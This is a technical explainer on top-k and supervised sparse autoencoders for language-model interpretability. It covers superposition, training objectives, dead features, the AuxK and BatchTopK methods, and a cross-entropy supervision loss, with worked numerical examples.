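# Top-k and supervised sparse autoencoders: reconstruction, concept alignment and auxiliary losses

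## Sparse autoencoders, features and concepts

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on the internal activations of a larger one. It represents each activation as a combination of a few features, drawn from a set that can range from hundreds to millions, and researchers hope that each feature stands for something a person can name. The technique is part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain what a neural network does in terms of its internal parts. Much of the work on language models builds on *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) and *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, 2023).

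### Activation vectors

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes them layer by layer. At each layer and token position, it holds a list of numbers called the activation vector. In Pythia-70M, a small open model that Cunningham and colleagues studied, the list has 512 entries. Later layers compute with these numbers, so the numbers must contain whatever the model has worked out at that point and passes on.

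It helps to know in advance which concepts a sentence contains. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, generated 29,645 sentences from the template "the [subject] will [verb] the [object]", using 77 occupations for the two nouns and five verbs. One is "the actor will see the chef", in which they count three concepts: subject-actor, verb-see and object-chef. Each concept pairs a word with a grammatical position, so "the chef will see the actor" shares only verb-see with it. Every sentence contains exactly three of the 159 concepts (77 subjects, 77 objects and five verbs). They read a language model's activation vector at the final full stop, because that token comes after the whole sentence.

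### Why single neurons mix meanings

In the simplest arrangement, each neuron would represent one concept. For example, entry 40 of the vector would be large when the subject is an actor, and entry 41 when it is a chef. Some neurons behave like this, but many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to unrelated things. In the small language model of Bricken and colleagues, one neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

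The leading explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more properties of its input than it has dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* how this can happen in very small networks. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but for exponentially many that are nearly at right angles. A network can therefore give each property its own direction if the directions overlap slightly. The overlap causes interference, meaning that one active property looks like a slight activation of the others that overlap with it. If each property is rarely present, two overlapping ones seldom occur together, so interference does little harm. In one experiment, a network had to store five properties in two dimensions. When the properties were present most of the time, it stored only the two most important. When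 each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an even smaller example, in which a network stores two properties in a single number. The number is +1 if the first property is present, −1 if the second is, and 0 if neither is. The scheme fails only when both are present, because +1 and −1 add up to 0, the same value as for neither. If each property is present independently in one input out of a hundred, both are present in one input out of ten thousand.

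A polysemantic neuron does not by itself prove superposition. If two properties are stored at right angles, one per neuron, and both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both properties, even though the directions remain at right angles and no information is lost. Bricken and colleagues also found polysemantic neurons in networks they had trained to avoid superposition. Whether or not superposition is the cause, polysemantic neurons are a reason to look for meaning in directions in the activation space, which may combine many neurons, rather than in individual neurons.

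### How a sparse autoencoder works

An autoencoder is a network that learns to output a copy of its input after passing it through a hidden layer. Here the input is an activation vector $x$, and the language model that produced it stays frozen. The first half, the encoder, turns $x$ into a list of scores:

$$a = W_e x + b_e, \qquad z = \mathrm{ReLU}(a)$$

Each row of the matrix $W_e$ belongs to one hidden unit. The unit's score, its pre-activation $a_j$, is large when $x$ points in roughly the direction of that row. ReLU then replaces every negative score with zero and leaves the positive ones alone. The second half, the decoder, builds the reconstruction $\hat{x}$:

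$$\hat{x} = W_d z + b_d = b_d + \sum_j z_j d_j$$

where $d_j$ is column $j$ of $W_d$. Each active unit adds its own direction to the output, in proportion to its activation $z_j$. For "the actor will see the chef", the ideal would be three active units, whose directions for subject-actor, verb-see and object-chef add up to the activation vector. The constant $b_d$ can carry whatever all the sentences have in common.

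A second case from Shi and colleagues shows why the ReLU matters. Three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, serve as both encoder rows and decoder columns. An input of length 2 along the first direction gets the scores 2, −1 and −1. The negative scores are interference. The ReLU sets them to zero, so the decoder outputs 2 times the first direction, which reconstructs the input exactly. If two directions are present at strength 1, the correct two units activate, but each at strength one half. If all three are present at equal strength, they sum to zero, and no method can distinguish the result from an empty input. The autoencoder therefore relies on few directions being present at once, as does the network whose activations it encodes.

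A sparse autoencoder usually has a wide hidden layer, unlike a classical autoencoder, whose narrow hidden layer forces it to compress. The width reflects an assumption that the network being studied stores more properties than it has dimensions. Bricken and colleagues trained versions with between 512 and 131,072 hidden units on vectors of 512 numbers. They chose a single linear layer with a ReLU over stronger algorithms for finding a sparse combination of directions, partly because it scales to billions of examples and partly because they worried that a stronger method might recover information that the language model itself cannot access.

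### The training objective

A wide hidden layer creates a problem. With twice as many hidden units as inputs, an autoencoder can assign two units to each entry of the vector, one for its positive values and one for its negative values, and copy everything perfectly. That would simply hand back the original neurons. So the standard objective has two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

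The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the input and its copy. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of all the activations multiplied by a weight $\lambda$ that the researcher chooses. A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer units active and makes the copy worse. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* that ReLU alone would not keep the number of active units small, because it removes negative scores but lets any number of small positive ones through. An autoencoder could also lower the penalty without changing anything else by shrinking all its activations and lengthening its decoder directions to match. Cunningham and colleagues prevent this by fixing the length of each direction.

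Researchers usually want to control the number of active units, called L0. This count changes in whole steps, so gradient descent, which improves a network by small adjustments, cannot minimise it directly, and researchers use L1 as a stand-in. It is imperfect, since one activation of 3 and thirty activations of 0.1 have the same L1, but their L0 is 1 and 30. An L1 penalty also shrinks the activations that remain above zero, as Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) note in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. Suppose one unit with a direction of length 1 has to reproduce an input of strength $t$ along that direction. Minimising $(t - z)^2 + \lambda z$ gives $z = t - \lambda/2$, so the activation is too small by $\lambda/2$ however strong the input is. Top-k selection, which keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero, fixes the count directly and needs no L1 penalty.

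For the quality of the copy, the usual measure is R²:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{\sum \lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert_2^2}$$

The sums run over a test set, and $\bar{x}$ is the average activation vector in that set. A perfect copy scores 1, and a score of 0.9 means that the copy misses a tenth of the variance. An autoencoder that always output the average would score 0, so reproducing only what all the test sentences share is not enough to score above 0. For sentences from a single template, R² therefore measures how well the copy preserves the differences between them, which come from the choice of subject, verb and object.

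### Features and concepts

A feature is one hidden unit of the sparse autoencoder, with an encoder row that detects it and a decoder direction that adds it to the reconstruction. Its activation is a number that the autoencoder computes. Elhage and colleagues instead use "feature" for a property that the network itself stores. A concept is a property that people define and can mark as present or absent in an input, such as "the subject is an actor". Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Position* and call a feature interpretable when its values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. This correspondence has to be checked for each feature.

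The standard objective is computed from the activation vector, its reconstruction and the hidden activations, with no reference to concepts or descriptions of the text. Reordering the hidden units, along with their encoder rows and decoder columns, leaves the loss unchanged, so the objective does not assign a particular meaning to any given unit. It also does not depend on how the language model later uses the activation vector.

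Good scores on both terms do not guarantee meaningful features either. Gao and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an autoencoder of unlimited width reconstructs perfectly with one active feature per input, by giving every input its own feature. On the template sentences this would mean 29,645 features, an L0 of 1 and an R² of 1, but no feature would stand for subject-actor, which occurs in 385 of the sentences. Real autoencoders are far too narrow for this. The method assumes that when the number of features is limited and only a few are active at a time, the

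best-scoring features will represent properties that recur across many inputs. Concepts that people would name often recur in this way, but whether the autoencoder learns them is an empirical question, and the features that reconstruct best may represent other properties.

### Probes, softmax and cross-entropy

When the concept is known in advance, researchers can use a more direct tool, the linear probe. This classifier multiplies an activation vector by a matrix and adds a constant to produce one score for each possible label, such as each of the 77 subjects. Researchers train it on labelled examples while the network stays frozen, an idea that goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). A successful probe shows that the label can be read from the vector by a simple rule, but it does not account for the rest of the vector.

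Training a classifier of this kind usually involves softmax, which turns a list of scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 for actor, chef and linguist become about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Since the probabilities add up to 1, raising one score lowers the probability of every other label.

Cross-entropy measures how far these probabilities are from the correct answer. With one correct label, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gave that label, which is about 0.41 if the subject is the actor and 2.41 if it is the linguist. With several correct labels, it is a weighted average of these negative logarithms, and training lowers it by raising the scores of the correct labels relative to the others.

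### Two ways to train

A top-k sparse autoencoder learns its features from activation vectors alone. For the example sentence, it receives the vector at the full stop, with no label for actor or chef. If a subject-actor feature emerges, someone has to find it afterwards by checking which sentences activate which features.

A supervised sparse autoencoder receives the same list of numbers together with the labels subject-actor, verb-see and object-chef. It must still reconstruct the vector, but the researcher assigns each concept to a feature before training, and an extra term in the objective, the supervision loss, penalises features that do not follow the labels. The researcher therefore does not have to work out what the features mean after training, but does need a list of concepts beforehand.

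## How a top-k sparse autoencoder is trained

Researchers choose k, the number of active features in a top-k sparse autoencoder, before training it. The loss consists mainly of the squared reconstruction error and has no L1 penalty.

### One training step

In the form that Gao and colleagues use, the autoencoder computes

$$a = W_e(x - b_d), \qquad z = \mathrm{TopK}(a), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d z + b_d$$

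and the loss is $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2$. The encoder subtracts the bias $b_d$ from the input and the decoder adds it back, so the features only have to describe how an activation vector differs from a typical one. Gao and colleagues start $b_d$ at the geometric median of a sample of activation vectors, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. Many implementations also add an encoder bias $b_e$ to the scores. In Gao and colleagues' tests this bias made no difference to the final error, though training took slightly longer without it.

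To keep the arithmetic small, suppose that activation vectors have three entries, that the autoencoder has five features, and that k = 2. After centring, one input is (2.1, 1.4, 0.9). Features 1, 3 and 5 each detect and write one of the three axes, in that order, while features 2 and 4 point in other directions. One training step then goes as follows:

1. The encoder computes the pre-activations 2.1, 0.3, 1.4, −0.6 and 0.9.
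2. Top-k selection keeps 2.1 and 1.4, so the activations are 2.1, 0, 1.4, 0 and 0.
3. The decoder adds up the two active directions to get (2.1, 1.4, 0), and then adds $b_d$.
4. The residual $e = x - \hat{x}$ is (0, 0, 0.9), and the loss is 0.9² = 0.81.
5. Gradient descent changes the weights slightly to lower the loss.

A ReLU alone would have kept four of the five scores. Most code applies both a ReLU and top-k selection, but the ReLU rarely changes the result because the k largest scores are almost always positive.

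The update in step 5 depends on derivatives, which measure how the loss responds to a very small change in each weight. For a decoder direction $d_j$ and a pre-activation $a_j$ they are

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial d_j} = -2 z_j e, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a_j} = \begin{cases} -2\, e \cdot d_j & \text{if feature } j \text{ is selected} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

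In the example, the update tilts the directions of features 1 and 3 towards the third axis, where the error is. Feature 1's direction tilts one and a half times as much as feature 3's because its activation is larger. The update does not change either feature's encoder row on this input, because the error is at right angles to both directions, so changing the activations would not reduce it. The bias $b_d$ also moves towards the third axis.

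Feature 5 points exactly along the error, and the loss would be zero if it were active at 0.9, but it receives no gradient. Raising its score from 0.9 to 0.901 leaves it in third place, so its activation stays at zero and the loss stays at 0.81. The loss would change only if the score rose past 1.4, and a derivative measures only the effect of very small changes. The feature's decoder direction gets no gradient either, because it is multiplied by an activation of zero. Feature 5 can therefore learn only from other inputs, on which its score is among the top two.

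Each update averages the gradient over a batch, which was 131,072 tokens in most of Gao and colleagues' experiments. After each update, they rescale every decoder direction to length 1. A constraint like this is necessary with an L1 penalty but optional with top-k selection, where it slightly lowered the error in their tests.

The gap between the lowest selected score and the highest unselected one is 0.5 in the example, but it can be tiny in trained autoencoders. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (Baker and Li, 2025) reports a median gap of 0.0001 on rescaled activations, in an autoencoder with 2,048 features and k = 256. Small changes in the network can therefore alter the selection. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) examines five public pairs of top-k autoencoders, each covering two adjacent layers of a small language model. Setting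 one active feature to zero at the earlier layer changed which features the later autoencoder selected in 74% to 89% of cases, depending on the pair. A feature that enters the selection jumps from zero to roughly the cutoff value, so the activations can change abruptly even when the underlying vector hardly changes.

### What top-k selection replaced

Earlier sparse autoencoders for language models mostly used the L1 penalty, which makes each active value too small by half the penalty's weight $\lambda$. With only features 1, 3 and 5 from the example, switching off feature 5 requires a $\lambda$ of at least 1.8. At 1.8, the other two activations fall to 1.2 and 0.5, and the squared error is 2.43. Top-k selection keeps the same two features but leaves their activations unchanged, so the error is only 0.81.

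Gao and colleagues checked for this shrinkage in real autoencoders by freezing the decoder and the set of active features, then searching for the activation values that gave the lowest error. For autoencoders trained with an L1 penalty, the best values were on average higher than those the encoder had computed. Top-k autoencoders showed no such bias. Correcting the values closed only part of the gap in error between the two types, so shrinkage only partly explains why top-k autoencoders reconstruct better.

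The L1 penalty controls sparsity only indirectly, so researchers find out how many features are active after training, and comparing two designs at equal sparsity can take many training runs. Newer penalties still have this problem. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained transcoders, relatives of sparse autoencoders that predict the output of part of a network from its input. One version used JumpReLU, which sets a feature's score to zero if it is below that feature's learned threshold, and a penalty designed to reach 360 active features, but it ended with 452. The versions with per-token top-k selection had 360 by construction.

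With 32,768 features, Gao and colleagues' top-k autoencoders had lower reconstruction error than L1-trained ones at the same number of active features, and the advantage grew with the total number of features. Top-k autoencoders performed about as well as gated autoencoders, which determine whether a feature is active separately from how strongly it is active.

A top-k autoencoder adapts to the value of k used in training. If researchers raise k afterwards, the reconstruction error falls slightly at first and then rises substantially. Gao and colleagues prevented this by training on two reconstruction losses at once, one with k active features and one with 4k, giving the second an eighth of the weight of the first. This slightly increased the error at k itself.

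### From handwritten digits to GPT-4

Makhzani and Frey introduced top-k selection in *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013), before it was used on language models. They applied it to small images, including handwritten digits and photographs of toys, to learn features that help a classifier. Their encoder had no ReLU, so the selection was the only nonlinear step. Sparse coding methods of the time ran a slow search for a good combination of directions for each input. Makhzani and Frey replaced the search with one matrix multiplication and a sort.

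They also proved a condition under which the shortcut selects the right features. Suppose that an input is an exact sum of k directions of length 1, that the encoder rows equal the decoder directions, and that no two directions have an inner product above $\mu$ in size. The k largest scores then belong to the correct features if

$$k\mu \le \frac{z_{\min}}{2 z_{\max}}$$

where $z_{\min}$ and $z_{\max}$ are the weakest and strongest of the true activations. For a sentence with three concepts at equal strength, the overlap between any two directions may be at most 1/6. If one concept is half as strong as the strongest, the limit falls to 1/12. The condition is sufficient rather than necessary, so selection may still succeed beyond it, but a weak feature among strong and overlapping ones is clearly the hardest case.

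Makhzani and Frey had already encountered dead features. With k = 15 on the digits, individual hidden units learned to represent whole groups of images in the first few passes through the data. Later passes selected and reinforced the same units, and the others stopped learning. To prevent this, they started with k = 100, so that every unit had a good chance of selection, and lowered k steadily to 15 over the first half of training.

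Gao and colleagues at OpenAI brought the method to large language models in 2024. They trained their largest autoencoder, which had 16 million features, on GPT-4's activations over 40 billion tokens. At the end of training, 7% of its features were dead. When they replaced GPT-4's original activation vectors with the autoencoder's reconstructions, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. On a more common scale, where 0% corresponds to replacing the vector with zeros and 100% to leaving it intact, the same autoencoder scored 98.2%. Gao and colleagues considered this scale too generous, because inserting zeros damages the model so badly that even a poor reconstruction scores high.

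Their experiments also gave a formula for the error as a function of k and the number of features, with one term that does not shrink as the autoencoder gets wider. At k = 32 this term is about 0.2, so about a fifth of the variance would remain unexplained however many features the autoencoder had. One possible explanation they offer is that activation vectors contain unstructured noise, which is much harder to model.

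### Why features die

A feature that is never selected gets no gradient on its own weights, so it cannot recover directly. When Gao and colleagues trained large autoencoders without countermeasures, up to 90% of the features died, which substantially increased the error and wasted much of the computation.

Many features are dead before the first update, as Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, found. With all biases at zero, a pre-activation splits into two parts:

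$$a_j = w_j \cdot \mu + w_j \cdot (x - \mu)$$

Here $w_j$ is the encoder row and $\mu$ is now the average activation vector. The first part is the same for every input, and the second depends on the input. Suppose that one entry of the activation vector is always about 1,000 while the others vary by about 1. A weight of +0.01 on that entry adds about 10 to a feature's score on every input, and a weight of −0.01 subtracts about 10. A feature with the positive weight therefore has a positive score on every input, and one with the negative weight never does, regardless of their other weights.

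Features can be dead for either of two reasons. Some have a negative score on every input, so the ReLU removes them. Others have positive scores that never reach the top k, because features better aligned with the average always score higher. Simon and colleagues derived the share in the negative group from a single ratio $\gamma$, the size of the average vector divided by the size of the variation around it:

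$$P(\text{always negative}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $C$ is about 4.26 for a test on 100,000 inputs. At $\gamma = 1$ this gives about one feature in 100,000, and at $\gamma = 10$ about one in three. The ratio also predicted well which of 454 combinations of model and layer would start with many dead features, with rank correlations of 0.82 for features that are always negative and 0.89 for those outside the top k.

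Centring the input well therefore matters. Starting $b_d$ at the average vector removes the constant part. In a layer of the protein model ESM3, centring cut the share of features dead at the start from 83% to nearly zero. In AlphaFold3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, it cut the share from 98% to under 5%. An uncentred autoencoder can learn the average during training, but when $\gamma$ was 30 or more in artificial data, 75% to 90% of features were still dead after two million steps. The problem is milder in language models. Simon and colleagues could train an autoencoder with no dead features for every language model they tested.

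### The AuxK loss

Gao and colleagues' main countermeasures were to start each encoder row parallel to its decoder direction and to add an auxiliary loss, AuxK, that gives dead features a gradient. It works in four steps:

1. During training, the program marks a feature as dead if it has not been active for a set number of tokens, typically 10 million.
2. For each input, it takes the dead features with the largest pre-activations, typically 512 of them. Gao and colleagues chose a power of two close to half the length of the activation vector.
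3. The decoder combines these features into a vector $\hat{e}$, without adding the bias.
4. The loss compares $\hat{e}$ with the residual $e$ that the active features left behind.

The full objective is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert e - \hat{e} \rVert_2^2, \qquad e = x - \hat{x}$$

with $\alpha$ typically 1/32. In code, researchers usually also divide each term by a measure of its typical size. Training costs only about 10% more, because the program has already computed all the pre-activations for the main loss and can use them again.

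In the earlier example the residual was (0, 0, 0.9). Suppose feature 2, which had a score of 0.3, is the only dead feature and its decoder direction is (0.6, 0, 0.8). Its prediction of the residual is (0.18, 0, 0.24), so the auxiliary error is 0.468 before weighting. A gradient step on this error raises feature 2's score on this input and turns its decoder direction towards the third axis. If the score later passes the cutoff on some input, the feature is active again and the main loss trains it like any other.

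Baker and Li treat the residual as a fixed target, as does Li. Otherwise, training could lower the auxiliary loss by changing the active features to make their errors easier to predict. The AuxK gradient reaches only the dead features' own weights in Baker and Li's version, but in Li's it also reaches the bias that the encoder subtracts from every input.

AuxK uses no labels. It trains dead features to reconstruct the error left by the active features, so a revived feature can learn any direction that reduces this error. On the template sentences, a revived feature might represent subject-actor, a mixture of several occupations, or some unnamed property of the activation vector. A low number of dead features therefore means that the autoencoder uses its capacity, but not that its features match concepts.

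AuxK often greatly reduces the number of dead features. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), a study of medical text retrieval, trained autoencoders with 9,216 features. AuxK reduced the average number of dead features from 2,713 to 38 at k = 64, and from 1,296 to 184 at k = 128. The averages with AuxK are rough, since each comes from three runs and has an error margin of more than 100 features.

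AuxK works less well on features whose scores are always negative. The auxiliary term usually applies a ReLU, which sets these features' activations to zero, so they still receive no gradient. On the ESM3 layer, about 75% of features were dead at the end of ordinary training and about 25% with AuxK, while centring kept the share near zero. Simon and colleagues found that AuxK mainly stops additional features from becoming permanently negative during training, rather than reviving those that started that way. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) replaces the ReLU in the auxiliary term with a function that lets a small part of each negative score through. In an artificial test, this gave a gradient to features that had received none.

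### BatchTopK

Ordinary top-k selection gives every input exactly k features, regardless of how much there is to represent. Gao and colleagues noted that it would probably be better to fix only the average number of features per input. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) do this in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* by keeping the n × k largest scores in a batch of n inputs, regardless of which inputs they belong to.

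Suppose a batch contains the earlier input, with scores 2.1, 0.3, 1.4, −0.6 and 0.9, and a second input with scores 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, −0.3 and 0.4. With k = 2, the batch keeps its four largest scores, which are 2.1, 1.4, 0.9 and 0.5, so the first input gets three features and the second gets one. Feature 5 is now active on the first input, whose error falls from 0.81 to zero. The second input loses the feature that scored 0.4.

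After training, an input's features should not depend on the other inputs in its batch, so Bussmann and colleagues replace the selection with a fixed threshold. To set the threshold, they record the smallest activation kept in each of a number of batches (0.5 in the example) and average these values.

On GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than top-k at the same average number of active features, and inserting its reconstructions harmed the models' predictions less. BatchTopK used a single feature for some tokens and more than 80 for others. It also did better than JumpReLU on both measures for GPT-2 small. For Gemma, it had lower reconstruction error than JumpReLU at every setting, but harmed predictions less only at the sparsest one, k = 16.

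Switching to a threshold can worsen reconstruction. Zhuo and colleagues tried a form of BatchTopK that pools scores across both tokens and layers, with a separate threshold for each feature. The unexplained variance was 26.98% during training, the lowest of any version they tested. With thresholds on new text, it rose to 29.04%, worse than with ordinary top-k selection in each layer, and the average number of active features fell from 360 to 289. They attribute this to thresholds that are too high, especially for rare features. A feature's threshold is estimated only from batches where the feature is active, and these tend to be the batches where it is most active.

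Pooling also favours long activation vectors, because a score depends on the vector's length as well as its direction. Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, reduced the influence of length in the encoder and left the selection rule unchanged. Reconstruction was equally good, with an R² of about 0.77, but average accuracy at predicting a labelled property of a text from the single best feature rose from 66.7% to 81.3%. The gains were smaller with ordinary top-k selection, so pooling is only part of the problem. Two autoencoders with the same reconstruction score can therefore differ widely in how well their features match concepts.

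### How recent work sets k and AuxK

Top-k selection is still widely used. According to *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the public collections Llama Scope and Qwen-Scope use it, while both generations of Google's Gemma Scope use JumpReLU. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers seven Qwen models. Its autoencoders each have between about 32,000 and 128,000 features, with k set to 50 or 100. Naihin and Stambler follow a common recipe for BatchTopK with an average of 80 active features.

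Increasing k almost always improves reconstruction, so no value of k is best for reconstruction alone. Reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches the length of the activation vector. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders with 8,192 features on vectors of 512 numbers, using AuxK throughout. In a test on 1.31 million tokens, 97% of features were active at least 100 times at k = 64, but only 21% were at k = 256, half the length of the vector.

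A very small k also makes dead features harder to eliminate. In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025), the sparsest autoencoders took much longer to revive their dead features, and some never revived them all. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests autoencoders on artificial data, BatchTopK left more dead features when an average of only 15 features were active, even with an auxiliary loss. Zhuo and colleagues use AuxK and also apply Makhzani and Frey's remedy, gradually lowering the number of active features from 3,600 to 360 over the first quarter of training. At the end of training, about 3% of features were dead with top-k selection, compared with 41% with JumpReLU and a different auxiliary loss.

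For AuxK itself, most of these studies keep the weight of 1/32. Li reduces it further when few features are dead, and *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives 0.1 as an example of its setting. Definitions of a dead feature vary much more:

| Work | k | Features | Dead after | Dead features used per input |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gao and colleagues | various | up to 16 million | 10 million tokens | typically 512 |
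| Li | 32 | 16,384 | 10 million activation vectors | up to 256 |
| Baker and Li | 256 | 2,048 | 1,000 tokens | up to 256 |
| Zhuo and colleagues | 360 across 36 layers | 32,768 per layer | about 8.2 million tokens | up to 360 |

Part of this variation is reasonable. If all features were active equally often, each of Baker and Li's features would be active on one token in eight, so 1,000 tokens would be a long time for one to stay inactive. Each of Li's features would be active on only one token in 512.

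A feature can also contribute little without counting as dead. Over a million tokens, 99.3% of the features in Baker and Li's top-k autoencoder were active at least once, but 75.4% were active at less than a tenth of the rate expected if all features were equally common. Conversely, the features that *SynthSAEBench* counted as dead were still active occasionally, but so rarely that they were not active during the window.

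## How a supervision loss assigns features to concepts

A supervision loss compares the scores of chosen features with concept labels and adjusts the encoder where they differ. Papers often call it an auxiliary loss, but that name fits any term added to the reconstruction error, including several well-known ones that use no labels.

### What "auxiliary loss" can mean

The usual auxiliary loss in top-k training is AuxK, which revives dead features. Other auxiliary losses encourage features to match across networks or training runs.

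In *SPARC*, Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini (2025) looked for features that mean the same thing in several networks. They trained a shared list of 8,192 features on DINO, an image model, and on the image and text encoders of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. Each of the three networks has its own encoder rows and decoder directions. For a picture and its caption, SPARC adds up each feature's pre-activations across the networks and selects the k features with the largest totals. Suppose there are two networks and k = 1. Feature A has a pre-activation of 3 on the picture and 0 on the caption, and feature B has 2 on both. Separate selection would choose A for the picture and B for the caption. Joint selection chooses B for both, because B's total is 4 and A's is 3.

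Their auxiliary term, the cross-reconstruction loss, takes the activations computed from one network and uses them to reconstruct another network's vector:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{s} E\big(x^s, D_s(z^s)\big) + \lambda \sum_{s \ne t} E\big(x^t, D_t(z^s)\big)$$

Here $x^s$ is the vector from network $s$, $z^s$ holds the feature activations computed from it, $D_t$ is the decoder for network $t$, and $E$ is a normalised squared error. If a feature responded to buses in DINO but stood for trains in CLIP's text encoder, the second sum would be large on pictures of buses.

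This loss did not align the features by itself. When features were selected separately in each network, 48.8% were active in two networks and dead in the third. With joint selection, 84.4% were active in all three networks and the rest were dead in all three. On a measure of how well features agree across networks, where 1 is perfect, the full method scored 0.80 and an earlier method 0.22. *SPARC*'s title calls the features "concept-aligned", but training uses only matched pictures and captions, not a list of concepts, so a feature can agree across all three networks and still represent something that nobody has named.

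*Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders* (Marks, Paren and colleagues, 2024) trains several top-k autoencoders in parallel on the same data. It adds a penalty that compares each feature in one autoencoder with the most similar direction in another, and that falls as these similarities rise. The reasoning is that a feature is more likely to be real if several autoencoders learn it independently. In a test on artificial data made from 512 known directions in a 256-dimensional space, features that more closely matched one in a second autoencoder also tended to match a true direction more closely, with a correlation of 0.625. However, a group of rarely active features matched across autoencoders but resembled none of the true directions. Agreement between autoencoders is therefore evidence, but not proof, that a feature is real, and it does not show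 which concept the feature represents.

A single objective can contain more than one of these terms. Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2025), in *SAEmnesia*, trained top-k autoencoders on an image generator with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} + \beta \mathcal{L}_{\text{sup}} + \lambda \mathcal{L}_{1}$$

The term they call auxiliary, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$, revives dead features. Only $\mathcal{L}_{\text{sup}}$ uses concept labels, so it is the only supervision loss in the sum.

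### One feature for each concept

The supervised autoencoder of Zhang and McCoy is a particularly simple case because all 159 of its features are assigned in advance to the 77 subjects, 77 objects and five verbs of their template sentences.

The encoder, ReLU and decoder are the standard ones, without top-k selection. The objective adds a third term to the usual two:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 + \alpha \mathcal{L}_{\text{sup}}$$

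To compute $\mathcal{L}_{\text{sup}}$, the program first builds a target $\tilde{y}$ from the labels. For "the actor will see the chef", the target is 1/3 for subject-actor, 1/3 for verb-see, 1/3 for object-chef and 0 for the other 156 concepts. It then turns the 159 pre-activations into probabilities with a softmax and takes the cross-entropy between the two:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{a_j}}{\sum_i e^{a_i}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{sup}} = -\sum_{j=1}^{159} \tilde{y}_j \log p_j$$

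The loss uses the scores before ReLU. ReLU would turn scores of −0.1 and −10 both into zero, so the loss would be the same for a feature that is almost active and one that is far from active.

The objective includes an L1 penalty, but Zhang and McCoy set its weight $\lambda$ to zero in all their runs, so they trained only on the reconstruction and supervision losses. They set the supervision weight $\alpha$ to 0.05 for two of the three embedding models (networks that turn a whole sentence into one vector) and to 0.02 for the third and for all three language models.

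### The gradient on each score

Substituting the softmax into the loss, and using the fact that the targets add up to 1, gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sup}} = -\sum_j \tilde{y}_j a_j + \log \sum_i e^{a_i}$$

The derivative of the first term with respect to $a_j$ is $-\tilde{y}_j$. The derivative of the second is $e^{a_j} / \sum_i e^{a_i}$, which is $p_j$ again. Therefore

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{sup}}}{\partial a_j} = p_j - \tilde{y}_j$$

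The gradient of the loss with respect to a score is the predicted share minus the target share. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so it raises a score whose predicted share is below the target and lowers one whose predicted share is above it.

Suppose all 159 scores are equal at the start. Each concept then has a share of 1/159, or about 0.0063. The gradient for each of the three concepts in the sentence is 0.0063 − 0.3333 = −0.327, so their scores rise. The gradient for each of the other 156 is +0.0063, about a fiftieth the size, so their scores fall more slowly. The loss at this point is ln 159 ≈ 5.07.

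As training proceeds, a gap opens between the scores of the present and absent concepts. If the three present concepts have equal scores, and the 156 absent ones do too, the loss depends only on that gap:

| Gap between present and absent | Share of each present concept | Gradient on a present concept | Gradient on an absent concept | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.006 | −0.327 | +0.0063 | 5.07 |
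| 4 | 0.171 | −0.163 | +0.0031 | 1.77 |
| 8 | 0.328 | −0.006 | +0.0001 | 1.12 |

The loss cannot fall below ln 3 ≈ 1.10, because three concepts have to divide the total between them. It approaches this limit as the gap grows but never reaches it, because each absent concept still has a small share at any finite gap. A supervision loss of 1.12 is therefore nearly perfect here. *AlignSAE* (2025) uses the same kind of loss for six reserved features, each representing a type of relation that a question can be about. Each question has only one correct relation, so that loss starts at about ln 6 ≈ 1.79 and can approach zero.

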